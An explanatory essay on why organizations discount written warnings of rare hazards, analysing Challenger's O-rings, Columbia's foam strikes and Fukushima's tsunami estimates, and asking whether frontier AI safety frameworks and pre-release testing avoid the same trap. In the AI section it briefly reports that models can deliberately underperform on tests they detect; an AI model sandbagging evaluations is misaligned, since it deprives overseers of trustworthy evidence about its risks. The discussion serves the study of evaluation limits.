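# Why organizations discount documented low-probability hazards, and whether AI lab safety frameworks prevent it

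## What it means to discount a known hazard

In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's east coast. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant to 15.5 metres. Both figures come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, opposed launching Challenger in the cold because the rubber O-rings in the booster joints might not seal. The launch went ahead the next morning and killed all seven people aboard.

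Both organizations had a written record of the danger before it caused harm, and both carried on. Accident researchers have long asked why this happens. The question now matters in practice for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence, because many of them have published policies that name the dangers they expect from their own products and the steps they intend to take. Why do organizations discount written warnings, and do those policies prevent it?

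A documented hazard is a danger that someone in or near an organization recorded in writing before the harm occurred. To discount it is to give it less weight in a decision than its estimated probability and harm would call for. (Economists use the same word for marking down the value of future money, which is a separate matter.)

### Ignorance, acceptance and discounting

Some disasters result from ignorance. When engineers designed the first Fukushima reactors in the 1960s, geologists were only beginning to accept plate tectonics, and the methods behind the 2008 calculation did not exist. The company can't be faulted for not using that calculation in the original design.

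In other cases people knew of the hazard, weighed it and reasonably accepted it. Dams, airliners and hospitals all depend on such decisions. Engineers document far more hazards than ever cause harm, and an organization that stopped work for each one could not operate. A decision to accept a hazard may still have been a good one even if the hazard later causes harm.

Discounting is the remaining case, in which people knew of the hazard but gave it too little weight in their decision. Primatech's *Disasters are Rarely Failures of Knowledge* (2025), a note from a safety consultancy, classes many catastrophic risks as "known knowns" and lists Bhopal, Piper Alpha, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon among its examples. That may well be right, but a list made up only of disasters cannot show how often accepting a known hazard is a mistake, because it leaves out the equally well-documented hazards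 that organizations accepted and that never hurt anyone.

Reasonable acceptance and discounting are hard to tell apart afterwards because they leave the same documents: a memo that names the danger, a decision to proceed, and an accident report. A flood with a 0.2% chance in any year does sometimes happen, and when it does, that does not show that the estimate was wrong or that anyone misused it, though hindsight bias makes it feel that way. The stated reasons do not settle the matter either. TEPCO staff told the National Research Council's committee that the company wanted to investigate the models behind its 2008 figure before acting on it. A company would say that whether it was being careful or hoping the problem would go away, and the committee only called the lack of urgency "puzzling".

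An organization can discount a hazard even when no one at the top has done so. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found, for example, that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about Thiokol's written recommendation.

Evidence from before the event can separate the two cases: how likely and how severe people then thought the harm would be, what a precaution would have cost, and whether anyone with the power to act compared these. Making that comparison requires a standard for weighing the possible harm against the cost of the precaution.

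### A 500-year flood and a five-year term

A hypothetical power plant stands beside a river. Its engineers estimate that a flood high enough to wreck it has a return period of 500 years, meaning that floods of that size occur 500 years apart on average. The chance of one in any given year is therefore 1 in 500, or 0.2%. The flood would cause $100 billion in damage, so the expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the damage, is $200 million a year.

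A 500-year flood has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, whether the last one was one year ago or 500 years ago. People often misread the return period as a timetable. The chance of at least one such flood in *t* years is 1 − 0.998^*t*, which is about 1% over five years, 8% over 40 years and 63% over 500.

Suppose a wall would stop the flood completely and cost 2 billion dollars. Over the plant's 40-year life, it would prevent about 8 billion dollars of expected loss, four times its cost. For a chief executive with a five-year term, however, the whole cost falls within the term, while the wall prevents only 1 billion dollars of expected loss in that time. There is also a 99 percent chance that no flood comes during the term, in which case an executive who builds the wall leaves the company with 2 billion dollars less and no visible benefit.

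Eight executives in succession can each reason this way and have a 99% chance of looking right, yet together they run the full 8% risk. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or doubts the engineers' number.

Longer terms would not necessarily fix this. If the company is worth 20 billion dollars, that is the most it can lose, and the other 80 billion falls on neighbours, insurers and taxpayers. Its own expected loss is then 40 million a year, or 1.6 billion over 40 years, which is less than the wall costs. Even a patient company will not build the wall if it considers only its own money. Primatech calls this by its usual name, moral hazard, which means that people who do not bear the full consequences of a failure tend to accept more risk.

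Refusing to build can also be sensible. At 10 billion dollars, the wall would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent. Even at 2 billion, much depends on how the company values future money. With interest at 5% a year, 40 years of expected savings are worth about 3.4 billion today, but at 10% they are worth slightly less than the wall costs. Expected loss is an average, though, and a town downstream would lose either everything or nothing, so its people might willingly pay well over the expected loss to remove the risk. Expected loss is therefore probably best treated as the minimum weight that a catastrophic hazard deserves.

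The 0.2% is the least certain of these figures. If the true figure is 0.02%, the wall prevents only 0.8 billion dollars of loss over the plant's life and is a waste of money. If it is 2%, the wall pays for itself in a year. Estimates of rare failures can vary even more. Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the Challenger commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. When estimates differ this much, an executive who would rather not build the wall can put it off by asking for a better estimate, without denying the hazard. Each year that then passes without a flood looks like evidence that the risk is low.

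### What a clean record proves

How good that evidence is can be worked out. Suppose that something fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run becomes, and statisticians conventionally draw the line where the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

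*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations. The paper gives the rule only for *n* above 30; smaller records need the full formula.

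| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The first row covers the space shuttle. NASA had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger's last, and on that record alone, the chance of losing the next one could have been as high as 11.7%. The record was little help in choosing between the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' estimate from the flight record alone.

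NASA later used 30 years of knowledge to re-estimate the risk of the early shuttle flights. It put the risk at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and about 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a press account on collectSPACE. John Shannon, then the shuttle program manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That seems fair for the exact number, but it is a poor defence of the 1 in 100,000 estimate, because people who could not know the risk had no grounds for so small a figure.

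The most likely rate is well below the upper bound. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate after *n* trials without an event, which gives 1.7% for 24 flights. There is also usually evidence beyond the record itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all available information, and warns that a 95% bound adopted out of caution can backfire when used in a further calculation. For the shuttle, the outside evidence was not reassuring. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought that even with special care, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

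A clean record is even weaker evidence about flood risk at the plant by the river. Forty years without a flood put the yearly chance of one below 7.2%, which doesn't settle whether it is 0.2% or 2%. Showing that the chance is no higher than 0.2% in this way would take about 1,500 years without a flood.

The formula overstates what a clean record shows when its assumptions fail. It assumes that conditions stay the same, so launches with seals at 53°F or warmer are weak evidence about a launch on a freezing morning, and years without flooding are weaker evidence once a new embankment upstream has narrowed the river. It also assumes that the system stays the same. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA analysis, found that the shuttle's risk did not improve appreciably over its first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed what was driving it, and that risk can rise when a program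 trades safety margin for performance. After such a trade, part of the clean record comes from a system with more safety margin than the current one.

An organization must also decide which events count against its safety record. A near miss is an event in which the hazard occurs but does no serious harm, as when a river rises to the top of its bank and then recedes. If the organization records a near miss as a success, its record becomes longer and more reassuring. Feynman found an example in the space shuttle's main engines. Aviation regulators treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but the engine's defenders at NASA proposed to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

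Near misses are very useful for estimating the chance of a disaster because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose a river has reached the top of its bank four times in 40 years without flooding, and engineers judge that one in 50 such rises would overflow the bank. If they are right, the yearly chance of a flood is 1/10 × 1/50, or 0.2%. A record of 40 years without a flood would not be enough by itself to produce this estimate.

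### Frontier AI labs and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what safeguards each one requires. For example, a framework may require certain safeguards once a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the contents of these frameworks as measures that developers "intend to implement" as their models grow more capable. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that proposed the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine stated conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

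These frameworks rely on tests before release, so the statistics of clean records apply to them directly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean result shows when the tests are prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The tests work well for common harms, since 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate at the usual 95% confidence. But they work badly for rare harms. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public test set, barely helps to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. The number of clean runs needed also depends on the standard of proof. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying automated control systems, needs only about 45 clean runs because it certifies a failure rate under 5% at 90% confidence.

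AI also fits the formula's assumptions poorly. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If a model has detected a test and follows one strategy throughout, a thousand good answers may provide little more evidence than one. Each new model is also a different system, so its predecessor's record applies to it only partly.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a rule for stopping tests once the chance of meeting a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen limit. The rule doesn't count failures of a kind already seen, because Li and colleagues reason that a developer can often fix or plan for those. The method therefore addresses unknown kinds of failure and leaves the developer to act on what the tests have already found. TEPCO's tsunami hazard was already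 known, since the company had an estimate of 15.7 metres for almost three years before the Fukushima accident.

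## The Challenger O-rings, 1977 to 1986

Unlike TEPCO, which had a figure in metres for its hazard, the engineers who worried about Challenger's booster joints could never put a probability on a failure. But they had more than eight years of test results, damage reports and memos, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, after its chairman William Rogers) later pieced together. In these records, engineers usually measured the damage rather than ignoring it, calculated how much worse it could get, and concluded that the next flight could go ahead.

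### The joint and its two seals

Thiokol built each booster from four steel cases stacked end to end. The rim of one case, called the tang, fitted into the clevis, a grooved rim on the next. Two rubber O-rings inside the joint had to keep the burning gas in, and putty filled the space between the rings and the fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure would push on the putty, squeeze the air ahead of it and drive the primary ring into the gap between the tang and the clevis. If the primary ring leaked, the gas would press the secondary ring into place in the same way. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

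Much of the design came from the Air Force's Titan III, a very reliable rocket with one ring in each joint. A second ring looked like an improvement, and NASA's selection officials specifically praised it when they chose Thiokol in 1973, though Thiokol's low price mattered more. Titan's record was weaker evidence for Thiokol's design than it seemed, because Titan's cases had tightly fitting insulation that held back the gas, while Thiokol's rings had only putty in front of them and took most of the pressure. Making room for the second ring also required a longer tang, which bent more easily.

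In 1977 Thiokol tested a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure inside a burning motor. The joint's interlocking parts, the tang and clevis, bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint. This effect, called joint rotation, mainly threatened the secondary O-ring, the backup seal, which could lose contact with the metal as the gap opened.

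Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then wrote two memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

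These early warnings were about geometry. VICE's *How Challenger Exploded, and Other Mistakes Were Made* says NASA managers had known since 1977 that the rings sealed poorly in the cold. However, as late as 1983, the analysis of the backup seal did not consider temperature. This matters for judging the early decisions because the people who made them did not know about the effect of cold, which now seems the most damning fact.

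### How the damage became acceptable

In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the classification document, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure.

A year later, after the second shuttle flight, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into the primary ring of a field joint, one of the joints that crews assembled at the launch site. It was the deepest erosion ever found on a field joint's primary ring in a recovered booster. No one raised the finding at the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

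Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. That December they removed the R, reclassifying the joint as a single point of failure, and listed the effect of its failure as loss of "mission, vehicle and crew". NASA's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

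The new classification, which credited the joint with only one dependable seal, changed very little in practice. Managers at Marshall and Houston told the Commission that they had still expected the secondary ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Several documents continued to list the joint as 1R long after the change.

O-ring damage recurred in February 1984, on the tenth flight, and this time Thiokol analysed it properly. Its engineers concluded that jets of gas were coming through small holes in the putty. They calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. Marshall therefore recorded that the erosion was not a constraint on launches.

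That left a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inch, and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, could then cite a safety factor of about two and a half over the worst erosion yet found in a field joint. Feynman objected to measuring safety this way. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because its designers never meant it to crack. He also found that the formula behind the erosion estimates came from fitting a curve to scattered data. Some points were at twice the predicted value, and twice 0.090 inch is well beyond even the later limit of 0.125 inch.

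Some of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, crews blew air between the two rings to test for leaks, and the air made holes in the putty. At low pressure, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so NASA raised the pressure. As the test pressure went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with ring damage in the nozzle joints, further down the booster, rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer testified that they had understood the connection. They accepted more damage to be more certain that the ring was in place, which was defensible only if the limits on erosion were sound.

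### The cold launch and the summer of 1985

On 24 January 1985 Discovery launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, found the grease between the rings blackened over as much as 110 degrees of arc. Gas passing a ring worried him more than a jet of gas striking a ring that had already sealed, because it meant the rubber was burning away before the ring had closed the gap.

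Two weeks later, Thiokol's analysis listed low temperature as a factor for the first time. Thiokol wrote that the next flight could behave the same way and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page version went to the shuttle projects office at Marshall. The version for the top-level review on 21 February was one page long. It listed "limited exposure and redundancy" as the reason the risk was acceptable and did not mention temperature.

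In June Thiokol reported a bench test of how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a firing motor, Thiokol was confident that the secondary ring would seal during about the first 0.17 seconds, but saw only a slight chance of it after 0.33 seconds. The bench test gave a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold, but it did not prove that a cold joint would leak, because it did not reproduce the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place.

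Worse damage turned up the same month in a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring had begun to erode too. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for every later flight, six times in a row before Challenger. He reasoned that the low-pressure leak test had missed a faulty ring and that the higher pressure would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect as well.

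On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, success or failure would be a "jump ball" and the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team. The memo had some effect, and Lund announced a task force on 20 August. The day before, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the full history of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that the information in this briefing was enough on its own to require a fix before the next flight.

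The task force soon stalled. In October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In December Marshall's engineering director wanted long-standing problems closed, and Thiokol's Brian Russell then wrote asking to close the O-ring problem, though the work on it was unfinished. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 the tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it no one raised the launch constraint in Challenger's readiness review.

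### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch that day because of crosswinds. In the afternoon Ebeling heard that the temperature at the launch pad could fall to 18°F overnight, and by evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah were on the phone with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. In a second call, which began at 8:45 p.m., Lund made a firmer recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

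Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly, comparing it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone replied that soot had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more soot had passed the rings on the cold flight, but he could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

Some evidence supported launching. In two tests at 30°F, a full-size ring under gas pressure had sealed before a joint would have had time to open. Thiokol had also fired a motor on the ground at 40°F without trouble. But the 30°F tests did not use a real joint, and before the ground firings workers had smoothed the putty by hand, which nobody could do on a stacked shuttle. Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the rule might force NASA to wait until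 April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay until they saw that no one was listening. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launch.

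Lund's explanation to the Commission is probably the most important testimony in the case. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. The burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait. No one could have proved that the launch would fail, because damaged joints had held on every earlier flight and might well hold again. Even a launch with a one in eight chance of disaster will probably succeed, so engineers cannot stop it if they must first prove that it will fail.

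Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, decided not to take the dispute to the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the dispute. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he would not have launched had he known of the 53°F limit. That is easier to say after an accident, but a written rule would have given him a clear reason to stop.

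### What the flight record showed

During the discussions on 27 January, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights that had suffered ring damage. These seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, show no clear pattern. The coldest and the warmest each had two damaged rings, according to the table in Simonoff (1999), which covers the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA could inspect. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included.

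| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | All inspected flights |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 0 | 6 |
| 70–75°F | 3 | 8 |
| 76–81°F | 0 | 5 |

All four flights below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with three of the nineteen above it. The Commission wrote three of twenty, which includes a flight whose boosters sank and could not be inspected. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 253. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data.

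The leak test could also explain the damage on the four cold flights, because all four came after NASA raised the test pressure for the field joints in early 1984. But the temperature effect remains among the 15 flights at the higher pressure in the Commission's table: all four cold ones had field-joint damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. The flight at 75°F, which seemed to refute Boisjoly, also had milder damage. Simonoff notes that its rings showed only gas leakage, while every other damaged flight had erosion.

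All four of the cold flights returned safely despite ring damage. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the probability of catastrophic joint failure at different temperatures. They used the 23 flights to model how ring damage depended on temperature, and combined this with an assessment of the risk that damage would make the joint fail. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's launch, and about 2% at 60°F.

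The 13% estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. But it would have to be 13,000 times too high for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 to be right. Even on a mild day, the joint had an estimated 2% chance of destroying the shuttle, which was high enough to require a new design. Waiting for warmer weather would probably have saved the Challenger crew, but later crews would have faced the same hazard.

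The managers did not base their figure on any comparable calculation. Feynman quotes the reasoning in a NASA document that the shuttle's probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carries people, and he asks whether this means that the probability is close to 1 or that it ought to be. He found the same gap for the main engines, where Marshall's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300 and their managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

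### Whether the engineers' charts were at fault

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, lays much of the blame on Thiokol's charts. VICE's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* explains that the engineers listed ring damage by launch date instead of by temperature, which hid the pattern that would have made their case. In *Visual Explanations*, Tufte called the gap between the task and the charts "scandalous".

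Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied to Tufte. According to VICE's summary, they argued that his analysis lacked rigour and put too much blame on the engineers and their charts, when those engineers had been warning of the danger for months and managers had dismissed their warnings.

Tufte is right that a full chart would have answered the main objection that evening, that temperature did not separate good flights from bad. But Marshall's managers understood what Thiokol was recommending and why, and NASA had the same flight records. Neither organization had plotted them in the year since the earlier cold launch. The engineers had a few hours to do it, and they needed the chart only because managers wanted proof of danger. Under the usual rule, which required proof of safety, the lack of any flight below 53°F would have been reason enough to wait.

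### Normalization of deviance and the rival account

The best-known explanation for why competent people accepted all this is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, summarizes it, people at the agency gradually redefined as normal what they had first seen as an anomaly. Poor communication between the layers of the organization, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy, made the problem worse.

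In Vaughan's account, the people who authorized the launch sincerely believed it was safe, because their organization had given them reasons to believe it. The rival account treats the managers as "amoral calculators" who knew the danger, weighed it against the schedule and chose the schedule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares the two accounts and supports Vaughan's.

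Much of the documentary record fits Vaughan's account. Thiokol's engineers wrote many of the justifications for flying, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. The expected-loss arithmetic also fits, because launching on time was a reasonable choice for a manager who really believed the risk was 1 in 100,000. The organization had discounted the hazard earlier, when it formed that belief and then treated each safe landing as confirmation.

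The night before the launch is harder to explain this way. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, calls Thiokol's private caucus an unethical forum for making the decision. Contrary to what Vaughan's account suggests, not everyone followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program manager, but he did not learn of the O-ring constraint.

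According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. It did not settle which, and the two accounts disagree on that point. Vaughan's explanation seems stronger for the years up to 1985. Commercial pressure must be part of the explanation for the evening before the launch, though it acted on managers who had already learned to see burnt O-rings as ordinary.

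### Columbia, 2003

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The joints never destroyed another shuttle, but on 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and broke a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

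By then, foam loss was as familiar as burnt O-rings had been in 1985. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off on every mission, and that the left bipod ramp had shed foam on about 10% of the flights with visible evidence. NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. Shuttles kept returning safely, as they had with burnt O-rings, and NASA came to treat foam strikes as a repair job between flights. It had treated cracked turbine blades in the engines the same way, as what Feynman called "merely a maintenance problem".

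The new safety office did not stop NASA from discounting known hazards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the program's safety staff had stayed silent through the long history of debris strikes, and that the organization tolerated foam debris without sufficient engineering justification. It also blamed years of tight budgets and schedule pressure. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's conclusion that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the accident with Challenger, so the board's comparison is less independent of her theory than it looks, but the record of foam strikes does not depend on her theory.

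While Columbia was still in orbit, an engineer proposed asking the Pentagon to photograph the wing with a spy satellite, but a superior rejected the idea. VICE quotes the manager Linda Ham asking about the foam in a meeting, "we've seen pieces of this size before, haven't we?" The group concluded that the damage would need repairs after landing. A few months after the accident, a test team fired a piece of foam at a mock-up of the wing, and the foam went through it.

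## The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

NASA's engineers had burnt O-rings to examine, but TEPCO's engineers had only calculations, because no tsunami had ever reached the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Over the plant's life, the calculated tsunami height rose from about 3 metres to 15.7 metres, and TEPCO responded to the last figure by asking for more research.

Much of what outsiders know about that decision came out in lawsuits. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) contains a detailed history, much of it in a dissent by Mamoru Miura, one of the four judges.

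### From 3 metres to 15.7 metres

Four of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 4, stand on ground 10 metres above sea level, and their seawater pumps stand at 4 metres. The original design assumed a tsunami of 3.122 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The reactors needed no sea wall against a tsunami of that height.

In February 2002 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard way to calculate tsunami heights at nuclear plants. Engineers were to take the past tsunami that had affected a site most, model the fault behind it, and vary the model within reasonable limits to find the highest wave. TEPCO applied the method and got 5.7 metres. But the method placed no earthquake source in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima. (The trench is the line off Japan's Pacific coast where one of the earth's plates slides beneath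 another.)

Five months later the government's Earthquake Research Committee published a long-term assessment of the trench. It dealt with "tsunami earthquakes", in which a fault slips so slowly that people feel little shaking but the tsunami is large. The committee counted three since 1600, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. Because the plate descends at a similar angle and depth along the whole trench, the committee treated the trench as one zone and concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen anywhere in it.

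TEPCO calculated what this meant for the plant only after September 2006, when the regulator told nuclear operators to recheck their plants against a new seismic guide. A TEPCO affiliate moved the model of the 1896 fault south to the sea off Fukushima and calculated the resulting tsunami with the civil engineers' method. Around April 2008, it reported a maximum tsunami height of 15.707 metres at the southeastern edge of the site, with water about 2.6 metres deep beside Unit 4. On the eastern side, the calculated wave stayed below the ground level of 10 metres.

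Geologists were meanwhile studying sand that the tsunami from the Jogan earthquake had left on the plains of northeastern Japan in 869. The committee's count began in the 17th century, so it excluded this tsunami. When TEPCO tried a fault model from the Jogan research later in 2008, it estimated a tsunami height of about 9 metres, which was below the ground the reactors stood on but more than twice the elevation of the pumps. TEPCO referred this question to the civil engineers too.

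| Year | Height at the plant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.1 m | 1960 tsunami from Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Civil engineers' method, with no source off Fukushima |
| Spring 2008 | 15.7 m | 1896 earthquake moved to the sea off Fukushima |
| Late 2008 | about 9 m | Model of the 869 Jogan earthquake |
| March 2011 | 15.5 m | Observed flood level |

TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, almost three years after receiving it. The earthquake struck four days later.

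The estimate of 15.7 metres was less accurate than its closeness to the actual 15.5 metres suggests. The committee had assumed a rupture 200 kilometres long, but the actual rupture was about 450 kilometres long and released more than 20 times the energy. Water came over the eastern side as well as the southeastern, and stood up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings. But the estimate was right on the more basic point that the sea could rise above the ground on which the reactors stood.

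### The yearly chance and the safety target

The committee put the chance of a tsunami earthquake somewhere along the trench at about 20% in 30 years. It had counted three such earthquakes in roughly 400 years, or one every 133 years on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or 20%.

An earthquake like that of 1896 breaks only about a quarter of the zone's length, so any given stretch should have one about every 530 years. The committee gave the chance for a given stretch as about 6% in 30 years. If *p* is the yearly chance, then (1 − *p*)^30 must equal 0.94, and so:

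*p* = 1 − 0.94^(1/30) ≈ 0.002

That is 0.2% a year, the same probability as the flood at the imaginary plant by the river. Miura cited the principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which an existing reactor should suffer severe core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. The earthquake was about 20 times as likely as such damage should be.

Such an earthquake would not necessarily have damaged a core, and TEPCO's 15.7 metres was the highest result from many runs of the model. But even with no other source of risk, the plant would have met the target only if fewer than one in 20 such earthquakes damaged a core. Someone who gave the committee only a one in four chance of being right about Fukushima, and otherwise saw no danger there, would still have put the yearly chance of such an earthquake at 0.05%, five times the target for core damage.

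### Doors, generators and a sea wall

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi needed electricity to cool their cores. If the outside supply failed, diesel generators would take over. The emergency power equipment for Units 1 to 4 was on the ground floor or in the first basement, so one flood could disable all of it.

Japanese practice was to keep the whole site dry, which for an existing plant meant a sea wall that would have taken years to design and build. Other measures needed less time. TEPCO could have put watertight doors on the rooms that held the generators and switchboards, and sealed the openings where pipes and cables passed through the walls. It could have placed a backup power source on higher ground, as the shareholders who later sued its executives argued (AFP, *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima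 operator ex-bosses*, 2025). It could also have shut the reactors down until some protection was in place, though this would have lost far more electricity than the other measures.

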